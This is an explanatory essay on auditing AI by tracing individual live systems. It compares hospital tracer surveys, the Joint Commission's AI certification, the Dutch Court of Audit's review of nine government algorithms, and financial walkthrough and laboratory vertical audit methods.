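# Auditing AI by tracing individual live systems from end to end

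## How hospital tracers work and how they reached AI

In an audit, an examiner checks an organisation against stated requirements and reports whether it meets them. The requirements may come from a law, a contract, a professional standard or the organisation's own rules. The organisation is called the auditee, and each documented conclusion about whether it met a requirement is called a finding.

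AI audits mainly examine developers, which build or train AI models or systems, and deployers, which use them in their own work or services. A company that sells hospitals a program for reading chest X-rays is a developer, and a hospital that uses the program is a deployer. A hospital that trains its own model is both. An auditor of either can test the software or conduct a management-system audit, which reviews the policies and procedures the organisation uses to manage all of its AI. A third, more concrete method is a trace, in which the auditor picks one AI system that people already use and follows it from end to end, examining the data behind it, who approved it, which version is running, what staff do with its output, and what happened when it went wrong.

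Hospital inspectors were following individual patients from end to end long before anyone tried the method on AI. They call it a tracer, and it is the core of how the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of hospitals in the United States, evaluates them. The Joint Commission is an independent nonprofit, founded in 1951, that evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). It typically sends surveyors to each one about every three years, on a visit called a survey. The Joint Commission's *Critical Access Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* (2026), written for small rural hospitals, states that the purpose of a survey is to evaluate compliance with standards. Those standards are based partly on the federal Conditions of Participation, which a hospital must meet before the public insurer Medicare will pay it, and partly on the Joint Commission's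 own goals for safety and quality.

### One patient, followed through the hospital

The tracer dates from 2004, when the Joint Commission redesigned its accreditation process. The Hospitalist, a magazine for doctors who care for hospital inpatients, reported that surveyors would spend less time on written policies and more on how staff deliver care. A hospital's written policies can be perfect even if its staff haven't read them. The old emphasis also encouraged hospitals to prepare for the survey, and the Joint Commission wanted them to improve their ordinary operations instead. These reasons for the change don't show whether it worked.

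Much of what outsiders can learn about the procedure comes from the Joint Commission's *How to Conduct a Mock Tracer*, an undated manual for hospitals that want to rehearse. The surveyor first chooses a patient whose care involves as much of the hospital as possible. Good candidates have moved between several departments, sites or levels of care, have just arrived, or are about to go home. The Joint Commission's *Tracer Methodology Fact Sheet* adds that surveyors will probably favour patients in high-risk areas, or those whose diagnosis, age or treatment allows the deepest look at how the organisation works. Both documents describe a deliberate choice, and they are a better authority than The Hospitalist, which described the patients as "randomly selected". A surveyor who chooses patients this way learns where care is likely to fail, but much less about how often it does.

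The surveyor then uses the patient's medical record to find and visit each place that treated the patient. The Hospitalist gives the example of a patient who arrived in the emergency department with heart disease. Staff sent the patient for cardiac catheterisation (a thin tube threaded into the heart), then to the operating room for bypass surgery, then to intensive care, where the patient developed pneumonia while on a ventilator. The surveyor starts in the unit where the patient is now, goes back to the emergency department, and then visits the catheterisation area, the operating room, the unit where patients wake from anaesthesia, and intensive care.

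At each stop, the surveyor examines how staff assessed the patient and took a history, how they drew up the care plan, what treatment they gave, and what they did to prevent infection. Infection prevention is especially relevant in this example because of the pneumonia. Examining the same things in every department also shows how the departments connect. According to the fact sheet, tracers let surveyors identify problems within a step of care or at the interfaces between steps. A review of one department at a time is weakest at the interfaces, since each department may have done its own part correctly.

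The surveyor watches care and reads documents, but spends most of the time talking to staff and often to the patient and family. In the Joint Commission manual, people rehearsing the role learn to ask open questions, to wait after an answer in case more is coming, and to remind staff that the purpose is to learn how a process works, not to punish anyone. They try to interview the person who did the task, but can accept anyone who does the same task. This is practical, given shifts and days off, but a stand-in can describe what staff usually do, which is weaker evidence of what they did for this patient.

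What a surveyor is checking, through all of this, comes down to a few broad matters:

- whether the hospital meets the Joint Commission's standards and safety goals
- whether staff follow the hospital's own policies, and do so consistently
- how well people communicate within and between departments
- whether staff are competent for their assignments and have the capacity for the workload
- whether the physical surroundings are safe.

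Under the second item on that list, a hospital must keep its own promises as well as meet the accreditor's standards. This part of the method carries over most directly to AI, where external standards are still limited and organisations write many of the rules themselves.

If something looks wrong, the surveyor widens the inquiry. Suppose the heart patient's case suggests a problem in how departments assess patients. The surveyor examines assessment more thoroughly and asks the other surveyors in the building to check it in their own tracers, to see whether the same fault turns up with other patients. This matters because a single case can't show whether a fault is isolated or systemic. One bad handover could be due to a tired nurse on one evening, but if the same handover fails for four patients on four wards, the fault probably lies with the hospital.

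Surveyors trace only a small fraction of the patients that even a small hospital treats in a year. The Joint Commission schedules 60 to 90 minutes for an individual tracer, though one can take several hours, and tracers take up about 60% of a survey. The Hospitalist reported soon after the redesign that each tracer took one to three hours, that tracers filled 50% to 60% of surveyors' time, and that a three-day survey included an average of 11 individual tracers.

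### Tracers that follow a process

The version just described, which follows one patient, is an individual tracer. A system tracer examines a high-risk process that runs across the whole organisation, such as how a hospital handles medicines. The surveyor still starts from patients, but chooses them because their care involves that process. To examine medicines, the surveyor picks patients who are on complicated drug regimens, are on drugs that do serious harm in the wrong dose, or have already had a bad reaction. To examine infection control, the surveyor picks a patient in isolation.

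The topics of system tracers have changed over time. The rehearsal manual lists medication management, infection control and data management, while the Joint Commission fact sheet lists data management, medical staff, human resources competency and emergency management. The Joint Commission also runs tracers on concerns specific to one type of care, such as suicide prevention in a residential programme, and on the physical environment, including fire safety and hazardous materials at the loading dock.

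A second-generation tracer begins when a surveyor conducting another tracer notices something troubling in a high-risk area and decides to examine that area, process or subject in depth. The manual's examples include the cleaning and sterilisation of equipment, diagnostic imaging, and contracted services, meaning work that an outside company does for the hospital. Most AI that hospitals buy could fairly be called a contracted service.

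The basic method seems to have changed little in two decades. When the Joint Commission introduced a new accreditation model for 2026, two of its staff told 24x7, a trade magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment, that surveys would feel the same and use the same tracer methodology as always.

### From patients to AI tools

In June 2025 the Joint Commission announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to promote responsible use of AI in healthcare. The two planned to write guidance and create a certification. In September 2025 they released draft guidance meant to adapt AI frameworks written for any industry into practices that a hospital could follow. CHAI published more detailed playbooks in May 2026, and in June the Joint Commission launched the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification.

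Doctors had taken up AI faster than their employers had explained how they were controlling it. Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026) cites two surveys. In one, more than 80% of physicians used AI professionally, over double the share in 2023. In the other, only 27% of clinicians knew how their organisations were addressing AI governance.

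The certification is voluntary, and its price depends on the organisation's type and size. Any healthcare organisation can apply, even if the Joint Commission does not accredit it. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the five areas of the certification as governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validating safety and effectiveness; and transparency, education and training. The programme certifies organisations and does not validate or certify individual products, so a hospital's certificate is not evidence that a particular sepsis alarm or scan reader works.

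The Joint Commission left many details to applicants. Ken Grubbs, who runs its accreditation and certification operations, told Healthcare Dive that it expects an organisation to keep some type of registry of the AI products it uses and to track changes to them. (Hospitals also call this an inventory; the general term is a register.) It is less clear which products belong on it. When hospitals asked whether the AI in their laundry's washing machines needed to go through governance, William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital and information officer, answered, "It's up to you." He would personally leave out the washing machine and probably include a CT scanner. Hospitals have the same flexibility over who sits on the governing committee, because the chief operating officer of a small rural hospital may also handle repairs such as fixing the boiler.

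The choice is understandable, because a rule that required seven specialists to approve an ultrasound machine would shut out the clinics that most need help. But the choice also leaves the auditee to decide the scope of its own audit, and a reviewer working from the register can select only the tools the auditee has decided to list.

### The first certificate

Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system with 18 hospitals and hundreds of other care sites, became the first organisation to earn the certification, in July 2026. The process took three weeks and reviewed an internal AI governance framework that the health system had already been using for four years. In its announcement, Hackensack Meridian Health listed the domains that the Joint Commission had evaluated, from privacy safeguards to staff training, but did not describe how the reviewer evaluated them.

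Joel Klein, the health system's chief digital and information officer, described the review a few weeks later in an interview for Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). He called the methodology "exactly the same as a hospital survey". The reviewer picked an AI tool from the inventory and asked to see everything associated with it, including the vendor contract, the data Hackensack Meridian had used to evaluate the tool, how it had put the tool into service, and how it had rated the tool's risk.

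The reviewer then spoke with the people who use the tool. Klein summed up the questions as whether staff follow it slavishly, whether they even know it exists, and whether it helps or gets in the way. One emergency nurse described treating the tool's output as another data point, like a white blood cell count, to weigh with everything else known about the patient. For Klein, these conversations separate responsible use from merely responsible implementation. That seems right, because the contract and evaluation report that can show a hospital bought carefully cannot show what a nurse does when the tool's output conflicts with what the nurse sees in the patient.

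The review resembled a patient tracer in that the reviewer chose a case, read its file and questioned the people who deal with it. But an AI tool has no single medical record that staff routinely fill in, so somebody has to assemble its file from the purchasing, IT, legal and clinical departments. The vendor holds part of its history. One tool may also affect thousands of patients, which makes it more like the hospital-wide processes that surveyors examine in system tracers than like one patient's stay.

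According to the interview's headline, Hackensack Meridian says every tool is traced like a hospital survey, but Klein describes a much smaller process in which a reviewer picks a tool. The health system does review every tool internally. Its chief medical informatics officer told Healthcare Dive that each candidate must satisfy seven governance pillars before it reaches a clinical setting. But this is the health system's own screening before use, not tracing by an outside reviewer.

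This account calls for some caution because it comes from an executive of the audited organisation, speaking to the trade press about an award it had just won. Klein does not name the tool, say how many tools were traced, or mention any fault that the reviewer found. Klein also does not say whether the reviewer followed up a failure or compared the approved version of the tool with the one in use. The reviewer may have done both, since Klein's list of requests ends with "among other things". The tool came with a long, heavily negotiated contract with one of the health system's biggest corporate partners, and Klein thought it a good choice because it showed how the organisation handles a complex partnership. It probably did, but a contract negotiated that heavily is also more likely than most to be fully documented.

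The Joint Commission does not appear to have published a review guide for the AI certification, but its guides for other certifications show how broadly it uses the word "tracer". The most closely related is the *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025). A first-time applicant gets 30 days' notice. One reviewer then spends a day with the organisation by video, beginning with a 15-minute opening conference and a 30-minute presentation in which the organisation explains its approach. The reviewer goes through policies, including one on validating algorithms, and checks the files of at least three staff members. The day includes a "system tracer", but this is a discussion with the organisation's leaders, who bring slides on security monitoring and action plans, and nobody follows a single dataset from its source to its users.

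The Joint Commission's *Health Care Equity Certification Review Process Guide* (2025) describes a tracer closer to the original. The reviewer moves through the building, talking with staff and watching daily operations. Klein's account of the AI review, which includes an emergency nurse and questions about real habits, seems closer to this than to a slide presentation. So far, though, the public evidence that reviewers for the AI certification trace tools at all comes mostly from Klein.

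Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, reported on December 2 that another accreditor, the American College of Radiology, will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027.

In an invented example, a hospital group has 120 AI tools on its register. One of them warns nurses that a patient is getting worse. Its approval file shows that the right committee signed off version 3.2 after the right tests, but the wards are running version 3.4. An auditor who reads only policies and approval files could miss the mismatch. Following the tool to the ward and looking at the screen would give the auditor a good chance of catching it in an afternoon, but would cover only one of the 120 tools. Should audits of AI developers and deployers rely on traces like this one?

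## What tracing has found, in hospitals and in audits of AI systems

Hospital accreditors have used tracers since 2004, but researchers have rarely tested whether tracers find faults that other inspections miss. The best test appears to be an Australian trial of a very similar method. For AI, the closest evidence comes from the Dutch national audit office, which examined nine algorithms used by public bodies and published the problems it found.

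### A trial at 17 Australian organisations

In 2009 a team of accreditors, regulators and researchers tested the patient journey survey, a form of tracer in which surveyors shadow a patient through the steps of care. *An empirical test of accreditation patient journey surveys* (Greenfield, Hinchcliff and colleagues, 2012) reports the results, and a later literature review, *Patient Journey and Tracer Methodologies* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), gives more of the figures. The two works share an author, so the review is not an independent check on the trial.

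The team drew a random sample of 18 healthcare organisations and collected data from 17. At each one, surveyors carried out a journey survey in parallel with the usual survey by the Australian Council on Healthcare Standards, one of the country's largest accreditors. In the usual survey, a hospital prepares evidence on each standard in advance, and a visiting team inspects the hospital against those standards. Using both methods at the same organisations was a good design, because differences between hospitals could not explain differences between the two sets of ratings. But the trial was small, with nine surveyors, 28 staff members and 38 patients, or about two patients per organisation.

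The usual survey covered 45 criteria and the journey survey covered 40. The team merged the criteria on access to care into one and those on information management into another. It left out criteria on how an organisation delegates authority because it believed a patient's journey would not reveal this.

Under both methods, surveyors gave each criterion one of five grades, from little achievement to outstanding achievement. Hinchcliff and colleagues report that the grades matched nearly three quarters of the time. When they differed, the journey survey's grade was lower in about 90% of cases. An organisation graded on all 40 criteria would have ten or eleven disagreements, and the journey survey would give the lower grade in all but one. These differences changed some conclusions about which organisations met the threshold for accreditation, and the journey survey was consistently more negative.

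In the trial's abstract, Greenfield and colleagues write that the journey survey rated most items lower, which seems to contradict a match on three quarters of the grades. Both statements could be true if an "item" is a criterion averaged over all 17 organisations, since low grades at three or four of them would pull its average down. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the methods disagreed far more than they did.

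The trial compared the two sets of grades with each other and had no independent measure of how good each hospital was, so we can't tell whether the lower grades from the journey surveys were more accurate. The journey surveys may have uncovered faults that the usual surveys missed. A surveyor who goes with a patient from one ward to the next can see a handover go wrong, and a hospital is unlikely to include that in the evidence it prepares.

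The same pattern could have arisen in other ways. With so few patients, one bad afternoon could have lowered a hospital's grade below what its usual care deserved. A surveyor may have marked a criterion low because the evidence for it was in an office the patient never visited. Hinchcliff and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed did not assess reliability, so it is unclear whether a second surveyor following the same patients would have given the same grades. A stronger trial would have checked both methods against something else, such as faults the researchers already knew about or the incidents each hospital recorded over the following year.

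The journey survey suited the mandatory clinical criteria but was less effective for corporate and support criteria. A surveyor who follows a patient can judge the nurses, doctors and equipment involved in their care, but doesn't see the board divide the budget or decide who may approve what. The team had already dropped the criteria on delegation for this reason, so the comparison left out some of the criteria on which the journey survey would probably have done worst.

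Traces of AI systems probably have the same weakness. Following one tool could reveal that nobody approved its latest version, but would be a poor way to find out whether the board gives the people who approve tools enough time and money to do that work properly.

Greenfield and colleagues concluded that journey surveys complement the existing method but cannot replace it. The people involved were mildly in favour of the surveys. Of the comments they made in 40 questionnaires, 60% were neutral, 27% positive and 13% negative. In follow-up interviews, 18 representatives of the organisations suggested that journey surveys would work better with clearer instructions for surveyors and hospitals.

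### What surveyors think of their own tracers

Accreditation Canada, the country's main counterpart to the Joint Commission, adopted tracers in 2008 without good evidence that they worked. This prompted Bouchard and Jean (2016), in *Tracer methodology*, to send an online questionnaire to 468 surveyors, the people who conduct tracers. The study's abstract does not report how many answered, although the 2017 review lists all 468 as the sample.

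Canadian surveyors are health professionals from other organisations. They begin with the processes that a hospital's self-assessment identified as priorities. They then decide which documents, patient files, people and places they need to see, and choose their questions, which they can draw from a central bank. They discuss their findings with the rest of the team before rating the hospital and writing comments for it.

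The surveyors generally considered tracers an effective way to collect useful, credible and reliable information. Their experience with tracers gives this opinion some weight, but they were judging a method that was part of their own job, and the study did not compare it with any other. Their complaints are probably more informative, because they had less reason to make them.

The main complaint was lack of time, which surveyors said often led to poor tracers. According to Hinchcliff and colleagues' summary of the study, surveyors based their decisions largely on what hospital staff told them and did too little independent checking of patient records and other objective data. Some surveyors called the results "virtual" tracers, as opposed to authentic ones based on observation. For example, if a nurse says that colleagues always double-check a dose, a surveyor in a hurry may report this as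 a finding without opening the chart to see whether they did. The reviewers warn that tracers done this way are open to bias and gaming.

An auditor tracing an AI tool could easily take the same shortcut. Asking a manager which version is running takes a minute, whereas checking the installed software takes longer and usually requires permission, which may be slow to arrive. Bouchard and Jean list management's lack of cooperation as the other main weakness of the Canadian tracers. Surveyors also depended on clinical staff to guide them, and some of those staff did not understand the method. Hospitals and surveyors disagreed about what a tracer was for, despite training from Accreditation Canada.

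Like the Australian team, the Canadian surveyors found that tracers fit some subjects badly. They named the physical environment, planning and service design, population health, and clinical leadership. One wrote that "too much emphasis is put on the tracers" and that they are usually unsuitable for administrative areas. The agreement is fairly convincing because the two studies used different methods in different countries. In an audit, a trace will probably be most useful for examining what happens to a case and least useful for examining how an organisation plans and leads.

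### How little other research there is

Hinchcliff and colleagues searched four databases for research on tracers in healthcare accreditation from 2000 to 2017. They found 27 records, of which three were eligible. Two were the Australian and Canadian studies. The third described how one American hospital spent 12 months preparing its staff for its first tracer survey, but did not evaluate the method. A wider search produced 16 more documents, including accreditors' guides, but none of them tested whether tracers make accreditation more effective.

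The reviewers were more positive about the use of patient journeys to improve care outside accreditation, where they saw "sound empirical evidence". In one of their examples, researchers used administrative data from four Queensland hospitals and found that patients stayed too long in emergency departments mainly because of delays in moving them out. In another, researchers analysed the records of 6,367 patients with dementia or delirium. Those who went to a ward that did not specialise in their main health problem had about twice the odds of death 48 hours after admission. These results are useful, but they came from statistical analysis of many records, so they are weak evidence for what a surveyor can learn by following two patients through a hospital.

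The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, the government body that had funded the trial and commissioned the review, agreed that the evidence was insufficient to show whether tracers would make Australian accreditation more effective. Research on inspection visits in general was still scarce at the time, according to *The survey visit as a key evaluative event in accreditation* (Due, Thorsen and Kousgaard, 2021). For that study, surveyors and the staff of Danish general practices were interviewed about how a visit produces information on compliance.

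Accreditation may not improve care even when surveyors find real faults, because hospitals may fail to fix them. The evidence on whether it does improve care is also contested. Hinchcliff and colleagues say the question is hard to settle partly because accreditation operates across a whole health system, which makes it hard to study by experiment. Its costs and benefits are also spread over many organisations, so they are hard to add up. A review of 20 studies found no significant relationship between accreditation and patient satisfaction.

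Advocates of AI traces therefore can't argue that the method must work because accredited hospitals are better. The weak results aren't strong evidence against tracing either, because accreditation involves far more than tracers, and an outcome can fail to improve even when surveyors find the faults.

### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

An executive of the first health system to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification described a trace but did not mention any faults. Public auditors have disclosed more. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is an English summary of an examination of named systems, and the full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), gives the details.

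The Court started with the inventory of algorithms from its audit the previous year and added to it from other sources, including a research institute's inventory, the national ombudsman's work, press reports and questions to its audit teams. It therefore relied less on the auditees' own lists than a reviewer who picks from a hospital's register. It then chose algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses, and those it thought most likely to be used improperly. It also wanted a spread of policy areas and technical types. Every algorithm had to be in use, which excluded pilots and anything an agency had already stopped using.

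Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees that apply legal rules or programs that match records. The other two, the image recognition system for passport photos and the police system that learns from past crime data, were complex. The table shows what each one does and what the Court concluded.

| Algorithm's task | Organisation | Met the requirements? | Main problems |
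|---|---|---|---|
| Matching traffic offences to names and addresses | Central Judicial Collection Agency | Yes | |
| Flagging welfare payments for municipalities to check | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Yes | |
| Helping decide who is medically fit to drive | Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Yes | |
| Assessing applications for housing benefit | Benefits department of the tax administration | No | IT controls |
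| Assessing applications for the state pension | Social Insurance Bank | No | IT controls |
| Assessing applications for Covid-19 business support | Netherlands Enterprise Agency | No | IT controls |
| Searching for a foreign national's earlier registration | Directorate-General for Migration | No | Outsourcing without clear responsibilities; IT controls |
| Judging the quality of passport photos | National Office for Identity Data | No | No independent check on an outsourced system; no privacy assessment |
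| Forecasting where and when crime is likely | Police | No | No bias checks; no privacy assessment; unnecessary data |

The Court reached these conclusions using a framework it had developed in 2021 with many government organisations. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical questions in all four areas. For each element, the Court judged how much risk remained after the organisation's controls. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any important element, so a failing algorithm could have one serious gap or many.

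The most common gap concerned access. Six of the nine organisations did not know whether access to the algorithm and its data, or the right to change the algorithm, was limited to the staff who needed it. When an organisation loses track of changes, it can end up with a version mismatch like the one in the invented hospital example.

The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of the passport photo system under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. As a result, the office could not check whether the system still did what it was meant to do, or see which characteristics of a photo it used. The office might not know if the system rejected photos of people of one nationality more often than others.

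By contrast, the Central Judicial Collection Agency had good control even though it relied on a supplier. It had a written agreement with the vehicle authority that supplies its data, and regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions.

The audit mostly found missing controls and did not establish that anyone had suffered harm. For example, the Court of Audit could not rule out that some algorithms treated groups unfairly, because most of the organisations had not checked for bias and the Court did not test the outputs itself. This limits the audit, but an organisation that cannot tell whether its system discriminates has a problem even if the system turns out to be fair.

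### How close this came to a trace

The Court of Audit examined the controls of nine live systems, but it described in detail how the algorithm worked within daily operations for only one, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's model for handling support to businesses that had lost revenue because of Covid-19 restrictions.

When a business applied, the model compared the application with other government data, such as tax returns, and estimated the risk. It automatically approved low-risk applications, and the money arrived within five days. High-risk applications went to an official with advice on what to look at, such as missing or contradictory information. Only an official could reject an application. A business that had misused the scheme before always got a manual check.

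The Court learned this by interviewing staff at the agency and its ministry and by analysing documents about the process. The exercise was therefore similar to the Canadian tracers that relied on staff accounts, although the Court also had access to the models.

It nevertheless found that the agency used earlier experience to improve new versions of the model, but had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. A general policy would not reveal this gap, which meant the agency could not show that it was approving and rejecting the right applications.

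### Would a policy review have caught the failures?

The Court of Audit did not run a separate policy review for comparison, so what one would have caught is a matter of judgement. A reviewer could have found some of the failures with little more than a request for documents. For example, seven of the nine algorithms, or the processes they belonged to, had a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks, but the police and the National Office for Identity Data had none for theirs.

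The passport photo contract is a harder case. A reviewer would have seen that the terms were missing by reading the contract itself, though probably not by reading the ministry's purchasing rules. But auditors have to choose a system before they know which contract to ask for, and choosing one already starts something like a trace.

A policy review would probably have missed other failures entirely. The police had collected data on nationality that their crime forecasts did not use, which an auditor can discover only by comparing the data collected with the data the system needs. Several organisations assumed that their systems were processing everything correctly as long as no error messages appeared. To test that, an auditor has to compare the system's inputs with its outputs and see whether any cases disappeared.

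The access problems are mixed evidence for the value of tracing. The Court complained that organisations too often referred to general IT controls when their algorithms needed specific protection against unauthorised changes and manipulated data. In a policy review, auditors could have accepted those general controls. But auditors can check who has permission to change a program in an ordinary IT audit, without tracing anything, and the Court had for years covered such controls in its annual audits and reported weak IT management across central government. Looking at individual algorithms also showed that this known weakness reached systems that decide on people's pensions and housing benefit.

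The Court chose its nine cases by looking for likely problems, so the result also shouldn't be read as a failure rate for the Dutch government. It warned that the nine did not represent all government algorithms and supported no general conclusions about processes, organisations or central government as a whole.

The Court required systems to be in use, so it dropped a model it had initially selected, which the benefits department had used from 2013 to choose which applications officials should check by hand. The department had shut the model down in July 2020. The Dutch data protection authority had found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. An auditor who traces only live systems will miss those that failed badly enough to be shut down, even though the auditor may learn the most from them about how the organisation lets such systems into use.

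### What happened after the audit

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. Because that would take time, she asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms in the meantime. They gave her enough assurance to allow it, though some of them worked for organisations that disputed the findings. In its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions.

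Two of the disputes concerned the police crime-forecasting system. The Court had reported that the police did not check it for bias. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the responsible minister said the police would tighten their procedures for recording such checks. This wording suggests the police had done some checking but documented it poorly. Outsiders could not tell whether checks had gone unrecorded or had never been made, but an auditor could have tried to find out by asking the analysts to show what they did and repeating it with them.

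The other dispute was about the law. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2022) that the Court had assessed the police under the general data protection regulation, when the relevant law was the Dutch act on police data. The duty to carry out a privacy assessment had entered that act only after the system came into use, and the police had then concluded that the system did not meet the conditions that make an assessment compulsory. If that is right, the assessment was missing but not required. The Court had defended its framework in general as based on existing standards, guidelines and laws, but that does not settle whether this requirement applied to this system. An auditor who traces a system accurately can still reach a wrong finding by applying the wrong rule.

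The Court has continued to examine individual algorithms. In February 2025, the state secretary for the interior told parliament in a letter that the Court was examining three in its annual audit, as in previous years, and that the organisations concerned already knew they had been selected (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The Court, called the Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch, also included a section on another police algorithm, iTrechter, in its report on the justice ministry for 2025. At three a year, an auditor would need 40 years to examine the 120 tools on the invented hospital group's register.

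## Choosing what to follow: a system, a decision, a failure or a change

A hospital tracer follows a patient, while the new AI reviews follow a tool, and this affects what an auditor can find. A surveyor following a patient looks at whatever the hospital does to them, and may come across AI tools that nobody mentioned, or two alarms that respond to the same problem and give a nurse conflicting advice. The patient's stay also ends, so the surveyor can see how it turned out. A reviewer following a tool learns much more about how the hospital bought, tested and approved it, but could finish without looking at any patient's care.

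The choice also changes which tools an auditor is likely to examine. An auditor who picks at random from a list of tools is as likely to examine one that a doctor opens once a week as one that runs on every ward all day. Picking at random from the decisions that staff made with AI last month makes the auditor far more likely to examine the busier tool.

### Four things to follow

A trace always examines one live AI system, but the auditor can follow the whole system, one decision about one person, one reported failure, or one change, such as an update. The table applies these options to the invented hospital group's alert tool, which warns nurses that a patient is getting worse.

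| What the auditor follows | Starting record | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system over its life | Register entry and approval file | Has the hospital kept control of this tool since choosing it? | Whether it controls its other tools as well |
| One decision about one person | One alert in the tool's log, or the record of one patient who got worse | Did the tool and the staff do what they should have in this case? | How often they do |
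| One reported failure | Incident report or complaint | Does the hospital investigate failures and fix the causes? | Failures that nobody reported |
| One change | Installation record for version 3.4 | Did anyone check the change before nurses relied on it? | Whether the original approval was sound |

To follow the invented tool over its life, the auditor finds out why the hospital wanted it, what data the hospital tested it on, and who approved version 3.2. The auditor then visits the wards, finds version 3.4 in use, and works through the records of monitoring, complaints and repairs. This is the broadest option and probably the slowest. An auditor may spend so long on the approval file that there is no time left to visit the wards.

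A single decision is quicker to follow. Suppose the tool warned a nurse about one patient at 2:10 a.m. The auditor works backwards to find which version produced the warning, which pulse and blood pressure readings it used, and how old they were. The auditor then works forwards to find who saw the warning and what they did. This requires an audit trail, meaning time-stamped records from which an outsider can reconstruct what ran, who approved it and what it did. If the log doesn't record the version, that is itself an important finding.

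Warnings the tool should have given but didn't are harder to examine because they may leave no entry in its log. To find one, the auditor has to start from a patient who got worse and check whether the tool warned anyone.

Tracing a reported failure might begin with a nurse's complaint that the tool gave no alert while a patient deteriorated. The auditor follows the complaint to the person who received it, then to the investigation, any message to the vendor, and the fix, and checks whether the fix reached the other wards. This is the best way to learn how the hospital responds when something goes wrong. It shows little about an ordinary day, and because the hospital has already reviewed the case, the file may make the response look more orderly than it was.

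To trace the change to version 3.4, the auditor asks who decided to install it, whether anyone considered if it needed a new approval, what tests were run, and what the nurses were told. The Joint Commission likewise suggests that hospitals look at new equipment, services and policies when they rehearse a tracer.

Unchecked changes can be disastrous. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of AI audits that look beyond the model, begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to the analyses it cites, the updated control software went into service without adequate review, and pilots had not been adequately trained to counter its errors.

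Following the change is the most direct way to find the mismatch in the invented example, but only if the auditor looks beyond the hospital's list of approved changes. That list will not include version 3.4, because nobody approved it.

### Which direction to work in

Accountants address this problem with two standard tests that compare a company's equipment with its register of that equipment. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, teaches both to exam candidates. In the first, the auditor picks items from the register and looks for them on the premises, to check that the listed items exist. In the second, the auditor picks machines in the factory and looks for them in the register, to check that the register is complete. The first test can't reveal equipment that is missing from the register, however many items the auditor checks.

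A common deficiency that ACCA found in its recent monitoring reviews was that auditors chose which sales to check from the ledger's own reports. ACCA suggests choosing them from sales orders or till rolls, since a sample from the ledger can't include a sale that the company never entered.

In the invented hospital group, an auditor could examine all 120 tools on the register and find the 5 with serious control failures. Another 10 tools with serious failures are among the 30 that aren't on the register, so even this audit would miss two thirds of the tools with serious failures. To find those, the auditor has to start from live activity, such as what staff have open on their screens, and then look for the register entry. The auditor could also start from payments. For ordinary equipment, ACCA suggests checking the repairs and maintenance account for purchases that belong on the equipment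 register, and someone auditing AI could check software invoices in the same way.

Starting from the register is still worthwhile. If the auditor can't find a listed tool on any ward, staff may have stopped using it months ago while the board still counts it as a safeguard.

The same reasoning applies to changes. An auditor who starts from the installed software and looks for its approval will catch version 3.4, but one who starts from the approved changes and checks that the hospital installed them may find nothing wrong.

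### The financial walkthrough

Other professions have followed single cases for decades, and their rules are more precise than anything yet written for AI. The closest match in finance is the walkthrough, which auditors use when they examine the controls of US public companies. Under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for these audits, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin, through the company's processes and computer systems, to its financial records, using the same documents and technology as the staff. At the important steps, the auditor asks staff what the procedures require. The auditor also asks about other kinds of transaction, so that following one sale can help explain how the company handles sales in general.

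The PCAOB distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. A control is well designed if it would work when competent people carried it out as written, and a walkthrough is ordinarily enough to judge this. It is harder to judge whether people do carry it out that way, but a walkthrough may be enough, depending on the risk and on what the auditor did and found.

The rules also rank types of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, reading the documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is not enough on its own to conclude that a control works. By this standard, the Canadian hospital surveyors who relied largely on what staff told them had too little evidence for a favourable conclusion.

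An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it is working. For example, if the alert tool has been running an unapproved version for months, one trace can establish that the hospital lost control of that tool. Finding the approved version would be much weaker evidence that the hospital controls updates reliably. The PCAOB adds that a control can be effective without working every time, so the auditor must still judge whether a real lapse means the control is ineffective.

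Financial auditors use a walkthrough to understand a process and decide which controls to test. They must also test the important controls that operate across the whole company. An AI audit that consisted only of traces would therefore rely on tracing more than financial auditors rely on walkthroughs.

### The laboratory's vertical audit

Laboratories use a similar method called a vertical audit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs its own testing laboratories, and its *ORA Lab Manual Vol. II* (2022) defines a vertical audit as the examination of one sample through all aspects of handling. The auditor might take one test report and check how the laboratory received and stored the sample, whether the analyst had the right training, and whether the instrument was in order. In a horizontal audit, the auditor examines one element of the management system, such as equipment records,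 across many samples, people or departments. The FDA tells its laboratories to use both.

The names are easy to mix up. Hospitals may call the same kind of audit horizontal, because the patient moves across departments. Asking an auditor what they followed is safer than relying on the name.

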